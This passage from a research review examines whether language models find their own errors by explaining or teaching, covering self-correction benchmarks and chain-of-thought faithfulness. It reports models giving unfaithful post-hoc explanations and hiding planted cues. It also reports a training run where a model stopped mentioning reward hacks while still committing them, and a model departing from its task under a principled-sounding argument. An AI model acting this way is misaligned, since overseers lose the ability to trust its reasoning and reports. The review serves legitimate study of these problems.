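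For graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for the length of the reasoning. They think the small models lacked the necessary facts. A reader can check a division by following the working, but spelling out the other steps of a chemistry solution won't reveal a wrong boiling point to a reader who doesn't know the correct value.

These results are correlations among 12 models, so they don't show that training a model to be more helpful to a weaker reader would make its mistakes easier to catch. The researchers did not test human readers.

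### Which side finds the mistake

In a prover-verifier game, the audience learns to find the author's mistakes. The helpful prover writes each solution once and does not go back to look for errors. It may become more accurate without ever identifying a wrong step, either because it gets better at math or because writing out each step prevents mistakes. The sneaky prover puts flaws in its solutions on instruction, so they are not hidden errors.

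In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a prover trained to write for a weaker verifier was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer. This is only weak evidence against the idea that writing for a weaker verifier makes a prover notice its own mistakes, because the same model was also trained to give wrong answers in a sneaky role. The researchers think this training may explain why its accuracy in the helpful role fell at the end of each round.

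Even without special training, an exchange with another model can help sort good answers from bad ones, though not reliably. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and discussed its answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which acted as the verifier. About half of the answers ended up with high confidence, and 59.0% of those were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others, but there were only 25 questions.

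*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a more direct way to get an author to find its own mistakes. The developers trained a model to identify problems in its proofs and rewarded it for fixing them before it gave a final version. This relies on a verifier trained to judge proofs accurately, not on an audience chosen because it is less capable. The verifier sometimes reported problems that did not exist, so the developers added another check on whether they were real.

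## Tests of whether language models find their own mistakes by explaining or teaching

Researchers have also tested the human practice more directly by asking a language model to explain its own answer and then revise it, or to teach another model, usually without special training. Explaining has helped some models correct their code, but most of the larger gains came with outside information, such as test results or the answers to similar problems.

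### Explaining code as if to a rubber duck

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method based on rubber duck debugging. A model writes a program, explains it in ordinary language, and compares the explanation with the task. If it labels the program as wrong, it writes a new version and repeats the explanation and comparison. The prompt includes a few worked examples of these steps.

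One task was to write database queries. One question was which countries have English and French as official languages, but the model's query returned countries where people speak both. The model explained that its query returned countries with both languages, compared this explanation with the question, judged the query wrong, and added the missing condition. Nobody had told it that there was an error. A programmer might find a mistake in the same way, by comparing what a line does with what it is for.

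Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, got 81.3% of the queries right at first. Its score stayed the same when it only judged whether each query was correct and revised the ones it rejected, but rose to 84.1% when it also explained the queries. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an open model called StarCoder, explaining added at most 0.2 percentage points. Codex's gain may not come from explaining alone, because in the explanation step the model also restated the question and was given up to two rows of the query's result.

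The researchers separated explanations from test results more clearly on 500 short Python problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| What the model had before revising | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 61.4 | 67.6 | 72.8 |
| Its own verdict on the program | 57.6 | 68.2 | 76.0 |
| Its own verdict and an explanation | 64.4 | 68.2 | 76.0 |
| Test results | 69.4 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
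| Test results and an explanation | 69.8 | 74.2 | 80.4 |

Codex did worse when it judged its programs without explaining them, and better when it explained them. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, adding an explanation to the verdict made no difference. Test results helped all three models more than explanations did. Chen and colleagues note that without test results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first programs. An overconfident model may explain a faulty program and still approve it.

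### Reviewing an answer without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models solve a problem, review their answer, and then answer again. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two reviews, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

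Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of review, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5's score rose to 84.3% under this procedure.

One of the review prompts asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer "and provide an explanation". The model scored 91.5% on 200 math problems before this review and 91.0% after it, a difference of one question. Two prompts that asked it to look for problems lowered its score more, to 88.0% and 90.0% after one review. Asking for an explanation therefore did not help, and may simply have made the model more likely to justify its first answer, which was usually right.

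The math prompts in the paper's examples had already asked for an explanation the first time. Comparing models with people is generally difficult for this reason, because a person can solve a problem silently and explain it later, while a language model often writes out its reasoning as it works. A later request to explain may therefore add little.

### Explaining why a program failed

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues gave models more help by first running tests on the models' programs. When a program failed, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong, and wrote a corrected version. The failed test had already revealed that there was a mistake, so the model only had to find it.

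A model can also discard a failed program and write another, so the researchers compared repairing programs with writing the same total number from scratch. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, it solved about 5% more problems than when it wrote 20 new programs. When it wrote two and tried ten repairs on each, it solved about 3% fewer than when it wrote 22 new ones. Explaining a failure repeatedly was less useful than starting from several different programs.

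The quality of the explanations seems to have been the main limit on repair. The researchers recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. When GPT-4 worked from their explanations, 52.6% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when it worked from its own. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the people's 80. People sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Weaker models also repaired more programs when a stronger model explained the failures.

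These results favor help from a more capable explainer, which is different from explaining to a less capable audience. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Adriano, 2026), another study of real bugs, found that models' repairs passed more often when their explanations of the bug scored higher. But this may be because some bugs are easier both to explain and to fix. *DePro* (2026) reports that models debugged significantly better when given a test their program had failed than when asked to try again with no new information.

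### Teaching a student model

In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a teacher model write 256 solutions to each of 181 math problems. A student model then used one solution at a time as a guide to solving three versions of the same problem with different numbers, trying each version three times. Each solution's teaching score was the share of these nine attempts that were correct.

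To choose the teacher's final answer, the researchers added up the teaching scores of the solutions that reached each answer. Suppose 150 solutions give the answer 12, with an average score of 0.2, and 60 give 18, with an average score of 0.8. The totals are 30 and 48, so the method chooses 18, although a majority vote would choose 12.

With GPT-4o as the teacher and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the student, this method got 96.7% of the problems right. GPT-4o got 87.8% right with a single answer and 91.7% with a vote among 256 answers. The student's attempts require extra computation, but in a separate comparison where the method used a similar amount of computation or less, 24 solutions with teaching scores still beat a vote among 256 by 0.2 to 8.3 percentage points.

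The gain depends on information that an author rarely has. To score the student, the researchers needed the correct answers to nearly identical problems. When they took the test questions from an existing collection instead, the method helped only with problems closely matched by questions in that collection.

In this version, the teacher also never finds an error. It writes its solutions before the student sees them, and the answer is then chosen by the totals. The teacher is like a professor who writes several sets of lecture notes and keeps the set whose readers do best in the exam, without learning what was wrong with the others.

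Ning and colleagues also tried a method in which the teacher does reflect on its mistakes. The teacher wrote labeled examples for recognizing false political statements, and students used them to classify other statements. The teacher then reviewed the students' errors, considered how its examples might have misled them, and rewrote the examples. After five rounds, the teacher scored 64.0 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy when it had taught only itself, 65.4 when it had taught a smaller model, and 67.1 when it had taught three models including itself. The researchers suspect that different students make more varied errors, which gives the teacher more to learn from.

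There is no sign that weaker students are better in general. GPT-4o did slightly better with GPT-4o mini as its student than with the much less capable LLaMA3-8B. The largest gain over a majority vote, 18 percentage points, came when LLaMA3-8B was both teacher and student.

### The same error in a model's own answer and in someone else's

People reject more of their own bad arguments when they think someone else wrote them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether language models similarly correct more errors when the errors appear to be someone else's. One simple case asked what 1 + 1 equals and put the wrong answer, 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui then let the model continue and checked whether it reached the right answer. Other cases had errors in longer math solutions.

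Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply) ÷ (success rate when it is in the user's message).

If a model corrects 55.6% of errors in the user's message and 36.3% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, so these models often failed to correct errors that appeared to be their own, even though they could correct the same errors when the user made them.

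Tsui had inserted these errors, so the models had not made them. When models were shown mistakes that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, but that were presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Disguising a model's work as someone else's may therefore help much less with real hidden errors than the 64.5% figure suggests. Since every answer in the test was wrong, the results also don't show how often a model would reject a correct answer from a user.

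It is also unclear whether authorship causes the difference, because Tsui's design can't separate authorship from the error's position. An error in the user's message comes before the model starts its reply, while an error in the model's own answer comes in the middle of it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) provides some support for an effect of authorship, because models rated their own earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs that the researchers attributed to other models.

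Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word doesn't explain anything or introduce an audience. Tsui thinks it works because models have learned that text after "Wait" often reconsiders what came before. Ordinary training examples contain few such corrections, but the reasoning that some models learn from contains many. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Training a non-reasoning model on 5,306 pieces of reasoning, many containing corrections, cut its blind spot by 76%.

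For these models, a cue to stop and reconsider may therefore matter more than having someone to explain to. If the same is true of people, a puzzled listener could help just by making the author pause. Extending the finding to people is speculative, because Tsui traces the models' problem to their training data.

### Self-correction in newer models

More recent models correct themselves more often. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic test, in which a model answers, reviews its answer and answers again. Reviewing improved the average score across models on every type of task, but the gain varied a lot.

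The largest gains were on logic puzzles in which the model must set several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but a model can check one by going through the conditions. The gains were much smaller on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are harder to check. The table shows the percentage of all questions whose answers changed.

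| Model | Puzzles: wrong to right | Puzzles: right to wrong | Exam: wrong to right | Exam: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On the puzzles, the models hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one, but on the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed almost as many answers for the worse as for the better. (The puzzle test used Gemini 3 Pro.) A model seems to benefit from reviewing its work mainly when it can tell whether the work is right. Explaining a step to a beginner might help in the same way if it turns a vague judgment into a condition that the author can check, such as whether a − b is zero.

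Stronger models may gain less because the mistakes they still make are harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Training can help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that a model trained to check its own solutions recovered better from errors researchers inserted into its reasoning than a model trained only to produce solutions.

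A model can also reach the right answer without correcting the error in its written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into several models' reasoning as they solved grade-school math problems. The R1 models gave the right answer while leaving the error in place 55% to 78% of the time, and openly corrected it less than 6% of the time. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors. Counting right answers therefore doesn't show how often a model identifies a faulty step, and a beginner who reads the reasoning could still learn the wrong method.

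A model can explain a mistake well once someone has pointed it out, yet be poor at avoiding it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify the answer a teenager had written, then learned which one it was and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. But when it judged answers without knowing who wrote them, it was the least accurate of the six and the most confident. Each session started afresh, so the model had no chance to apply what it had said.

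### Extra computation, test results and second opinions

A model that explains its answer also writes more text, which gives it more computation, and it may see test results or get an explanation from another model. Any of these could help it find its mistakes, and the main studies differ in how well they separate them from the explaining itself.

| Study | Does it isolate explaining? | Does it account for extra computation? | Outside help |
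|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Partly, by comparing verdicts with and without explanations | Partly | Query or test results, except in some runs |
| Huang and colleagues | No | Yes, for debates between models | None in the main tests |
| Olausson and colleagues | No, but it varies who explains | Yes | Test results |
| Ning and colleagues | No | Yes, in a separate comparison | Students' results and correct answers to similar problems |
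| Tsui | No | Yes, with the same length limit for both conditions | None |
| Stav and colleagues | No | No | None |

In the first study, Codex did as well by writing one database query and debugging it as by writing 16 queries and choosing the most common result, which suggests that debugging used computation efficiently. But Codex wrote more when it explained a query than when it only gave a verdict, and the researchers did not test whether another kind of review of the same length would have worked as well.

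A second opinion from the same model can help less than a vote among separate answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's answers to math problems. With nine answers in total, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. The debate still did better than a single answer, apparently because there were more answers to choose from. The repairs based on people's explanations are better evidence that a second view helps, since GPT-4 made the same number of attempts with each explanation and succeeded more often with the people's.

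### Asking a model to teach a non-expert

*RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) is the closest test of explaining to a novice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to choose the better of two answers written by GPT-4o. The prompt told it to study the material, explain the topic in plain words to someone unfamiliar with it, find gaps in the explanation, and then simplify it. The model chose correctly in 74.0% of 350 pairs, compared with 64.6% with an ordinary prompt.

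Most of that difference could come from extra computation. The ordinary prompt was an instruction to reply with only the letter A or B, so the model wrote about 5 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, compared with about 480 when it taught the topic. Morandi also estimates that about 3 of the 9.4 percentage points came from a clearer format for the final answer.

A pilot test gave a fairer comparison, between the teaching prompt and other prompts that asked for reasoning, including "let's think step by step" and one that had the model debate itself. The teaching prompt scored 3 to 7 percentage points higher than the others. But the pilot had only 50 questions, so that lead is about two to four questions and could easily be due to chance. In a separate test on all 350 pairs, the model scored lower, at 70.4%, when asked to criticize its own judgment as well as teach the topic.

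The model was judging another model's answers, so the experiment did not test whether teaching exposes mistakes in the teacher's own finished work. The non-expert was only described in the prompt, so it could not ask questions. The prompt also told the model to look for gaps, so the imagined reader may have made no difference. Running the same prompt with "an expert" in place of "someone unfamiliar" would help show whether the reader's lack of knowledge matters.

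## Why language models' explanations tend to defend their errors

Explaining an answer can expose a mistake only if the explanation covers the reasoning that contains it. Language models often give plausible explanations that leave out what led to the answer. When the answer is wrong, the model may defend it with reasons that had little to do with the mistake, so checking those reasons may not reveal the error.

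Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer. A faithful explanation can still contain an error. If a model proves that 2 = 1 by assuming a = b and cancelling a − b, and its explanation includes that step, a reader who knows that you can't divide by zero can find the mistake. An explanation is *post-hoc* if the model gives it after the answer is fixed. It may be a rationalization, like the arguments people have given for political opinions they had never expressed.

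### Planting a cue in the question

It is hard to see how a model reached an answer, so researchers influence the answer themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it. A typical test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
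4. Check whether the explanation says that the cue had an influence. Another language model usually does this.

*CRoS* (2026) took questions a model had answered correctly and added cues that suggest wrong answers. If the model then got a question wrong, the cue probably caused the mistake. Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly, and a misleading cue makes it switch to the wrong answer on 80 of them. If its explanations mention the cue's influence in 20 of those cases, it scores 25%. In the other 60, it defends a wrong answer without mentioning the cue.

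*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

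In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models that reason at length before they answer. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives a figure well under 20%, perhaps because the rates varied among the six kinds of cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some reasoning models have even said they saw no hint in a question when they had used one.

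Many researchers still rely on these explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% depended on the written reasoning being faithful, either for a method or for a safety argument.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation leaves most of it out. They repeated the cue test with three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then tested those explanations in other ways, including replacing the model's written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer, even though it didn't mention the cue. The answer changed more than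 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one.

They also had each model write many explanations of the same answer, to see whether any would mention the cue. If c out of n explanations mention it, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 such explanations out of 10, a reader who sees one has a 20% chance of learning about the cue, and a reader who sees four has a 67% chance. When the cue was a professor's opinion and k was 16, this figure was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the cue was a black square beside an option or a label in the question's hidden formatting, extra explanations made little difference.

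This is a good reason not to call every omission a falsehood, but it matters less to someone looking for a mistake. If the professor's remark caused the wrong answer, a reader can't trace the mistake to the remark from an explanation that leaves it out, whatever the reason. Few readers will ask for 16 explanations in the hope that one mentions the remark.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

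Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without them. They gave 15 models pairs of yes-or-no questions that should have opposite answers. One pair compared the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 99% of 200 attempts. In one attempt, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 63% of the time. For this question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

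The full experiment used 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on that kind of question by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that leaning gives the wrong answer.

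The table shows the share of pairs that met all three for some of the models.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These rates are far lower than those in the cue tests, partly because the conditions are strict and partly because nobody was trying to mislead the models. The models are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

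Models often changed the facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two versions. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, which could explain these changes. But in a typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs had the same facts but different arguments, as with the salt flat, and differences in recall can't explain those.

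More time to reason did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate increased slightly when its reasoning limit went from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the higher limit, it invented reasons for answering yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

Arcuschin and colleagues also studied problems from the Putnam exam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. It tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. It had shown no such examination, so although its final answer, n = 1, is correct, a large part of the proof is missing.

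In a new chat, the same model judged that step to be obviously invalid. So it could recognize the flaw, but had covered it with a confident phrase when writing the solution. The researchers also had models retry problems where an earlier solution contained a confirmed shortcut of this kind. Of the new solutions, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

The researchers conclude that written reasoning is more useful for rejecting a bad answer than for confirming a good one. The same was true in the invented example of 100 answers.

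### How a model adds 36 and 59

These tests show that an explanation is missing something or contradicts another one, but not how the model reached its answer. To study this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more interpretable copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used it to trace how the model's *features* affect one another. Features are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They checked their findings by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

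When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other found the last digit, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the answer in the same conversation, they found the two routes again.

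An unfaithful explanation could still catch a mistake, because writing it may amount to solving the problem again in a different way. Suppose the model's estimate was off and it answered 85. If it then worked through the school method properly, it would get 95, and the mismatch would reveal the error. But if it wrote its explanation to fit the answer, it could add 3 and 5 to get 8, leave out the carried 1, and arrive at 85.

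Lindsey and colleagues found the model doing something like this on a harder problem. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had got 4 by hand. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, its reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, it always calculated 8 and reached the right answer, whatever the user had suggested. So the model worked backwards when it couldn't easily do the calculation, which is also when an explanation that reveals mistakes would be most useful.

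How often this happens is unknown. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successful cases. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer description of the same research, adds that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### The answer may come first

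A model could defend its errors for several reasons, and more than one may affect the same answer. The most obvious is that the answer is already fixed when the explanation begins. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test for this, in which researchers cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and ask for the answer. If the answer stops changing early, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the rest of the reasoning.

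*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such an answer "pre-committed" and cites earlier experiments in which models might give the same answer even after researchers replaced their reasoning with incorrect reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues could partly detect from a model's internal activity whether it leaned towards yes or no before it wrote any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

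But a fixed answer doesn't have to come with a false explanation. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can still explain correctly why. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models that started with a strong belief about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful explanations were more likely when the belief was weak. Some evidence also suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, which fits the contrast between the square root and the cosine.

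### One false claim leading to another

An early mistake can lead to further mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. A model can't reliably answer such questions without intermediate steps, but both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got about 40% right, and GPT-4 only 17%.

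Whenever the models were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this *hallucination snowballing*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and here the first one leads the model to produce others consistent with it.

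An author explaining finished work runs a similar risk, because the answer is already on the page and a coherent continuation has to support it. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question put the reasoning before the answer, and the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. But when the models still got a question wrong, about 95% of their responses included a false claim that the model would reject when asked about it separately. In one, ChatGPT listed a flight that didn't exist and then used it in its route.

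The problem may be worse in larger models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compared versions of the Qwen3 model with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the smallest version, an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely to follow another unsupported claim as to follow a supported one. In the largest, it was 2.85 times as likely. Part of this is because a model that knows nothing about a topic will get claim after claim wrong. Among responses that contained both kinds of claim, where the model presumably knew something, the effect was smaller but still present, at 1.08 times in the smallest version and 1.71 times in the largest.

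### The same model may repeat the same mistake

A language model uses the same *weights* (the numbers set during training) to produce both the answer and the explanation. If those weights encode a false rule, the model will probably use the rule again when it explains. A model that has learned that cancelling is always valid would cancel a − b in the false proof and then teach the same rule to a beginner.

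In the snowballing experiment, this could account for the false claims that the models still accepted in a new session, about 33% of ChatGPT's and 13% of GPT-4's, so it was not the main cause there. But every claim in that check was false, so a model that simply tended to answer "no" would also have seemed good at recognizing its mistakes. The claims were also easy to check, and models may fail to recognize a larger share of their errors on harder problems.

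The two causes need different remedies. If a model is defending an answer it would reject on its own, showing it the doubtful step in a new chat may be enough. If it has learned a false rule, someone else has to supply the right one, which a beginner can't do.

### Models may not be able to observe their own computation

Lindsey and colleagues suggest another cause for the addition case. A model learns to add by having its weights adjusted until it produces the right numbers, but it learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote in its training text. These processes are separate, so the model may describe how a person would add because it can't observe how it adds. People also have to guess at some of their own thinking, as Ericsson and Simon warned.

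It is less clear that this explains the cue tests. The cue is in the question, so a model needs no special insight to mention it. The model may be unable to tell whether the cue changed its answer, but models do sometimes report that it did, as the 25% and 39% figures show, and one of Zaman and Srivastava's small models usually did so at least once in 16 attempts. Models may therefore have some, though inconsistent, access to what influenced them.

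### Training may reward convincing text

Training can also favor explanations that hide problems. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that when developers reward a model only for its final answer, the reward doesn't depend on whether each step is correct or whether the explanation discloses a missing one. In Anthropic's 2025 study, this kind of training made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

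Training a model to please people can't be the whole explanation, though it is a plausible part of it. Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave unfaithful answers to 3.25% of Arcuschin's pairs, compared with 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had. The comparison is rough because the models are different versions of Llama.

Safety training may teach a model to defend departures from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stay faithful to a source document, including documents it calls "opposing sources". With those sources, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from the task. GPT-4o more often departed from the task without saying anything, and DeepSeek-V3 was faithful 81.3% of the time. Someone who read Claude's reasoning without the original instructions would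 see a responsible-looking argument and no sign that Claude had set the task aside. However, the three models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

The most direct evidence about training comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage. It concerns *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward through a shortcut that the developers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without doing its job. To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analyzed a small run that had put direct pressure on that reasoning. Over the course of training:

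- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model had learned to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of which the model didn't mention, there were 126 by the end, 46 of which it didn't mention. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less often. But this was one small run, and Google did not use it for any model it released.

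A shortcut that the model describes is not a hidden error. The result shows that an audience's reaction can lead a model to leave out the sentence that would have revealed a problem. Training a model to write for beginners and rewarding it when they are satisfied risks teaching it to leave out its doubts.

Training can also make models more open. Arcuschin and colleagues cite later research by Turpin and others, in which training models to mention what influenced them cut the rate of undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.

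### Rewarding a separate confession

The strongest evidence that models can report their own failings comes from OpenAI's 2025 work on *confessions*, in which a model writes a report after giving its main answer. According to VentureBeat, the report must list all the instructions the model was supposed to follow, assess how well it followed them, and mention any uncertainties or judgment calls. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty.

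In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line. They explain, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that a model that cheated on the main task can earn a reward for admitting it and still keep the reward it got by cheating, so it loses nothing by confessing. This avoids the problem in Google's run, where the model did better if it kept quiet.

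OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5 Thinking. According to a post about the paper on Mitra's personal blog, the model confessed in 100% of the cases where it had schemed or hacked its reward, and in 80% to 95% of the cases where it had wrongly followed a user's instruction over a developer's.

In another experiment, the researchers used a weak, easily fooled judge to train both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. This is encouraging for less capable audiences because it suggests that a weak judge can still reward honesty when the model gains nothing by lying, possibly because telling the truth is easier than inventing a convincing lie.

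The method has limits. Even in the cases Mitra describes, the model sometimes failed to confess to breaking the order of instructions. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, that the experiments were fairly small, and that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. It also raises the question of whether more capable models could learn to seem honest in their confessions while cheating in subtler ways. A January 2026 follow-up by Barak and colleagues, which they describe as informal and speculative, looks further at the effect of training and makes a preliminary comparison with monitoring a model's chain of thought.

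The high rates are also for misconduct, such as cheating on a task, and Mitra notes that in these cases the model knows what it did, which isn't true of a hidden error. The Putnam shortcut is an intermediate case. Claude could tell in a new chat that the step was invalid, so a model rewarded for honesty might well admit that it had tried only one example. But a model that believes cancelling is always valid could divide by zero while proving that two equal numbers satisfy a false but plausible formula, then honestly confess that it had followed every instruction, with the error still in the proof.

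## Experiments with people who judge answers they could not have produced

If an author defends a mistake instead of noticing it, the audience has to catch it. A reader who couldn't have done the work often has little to go on except the explanation. If the explanation makes readers equally more likely to accept right and wrong answers, it persuades them without helping them tell the two apart. Researchers can detect this only by reporting results for right and wrong answers separately, but the main results of the 45-second checks of math solutions combined them.

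### Accepting advice because it comes with an explanation

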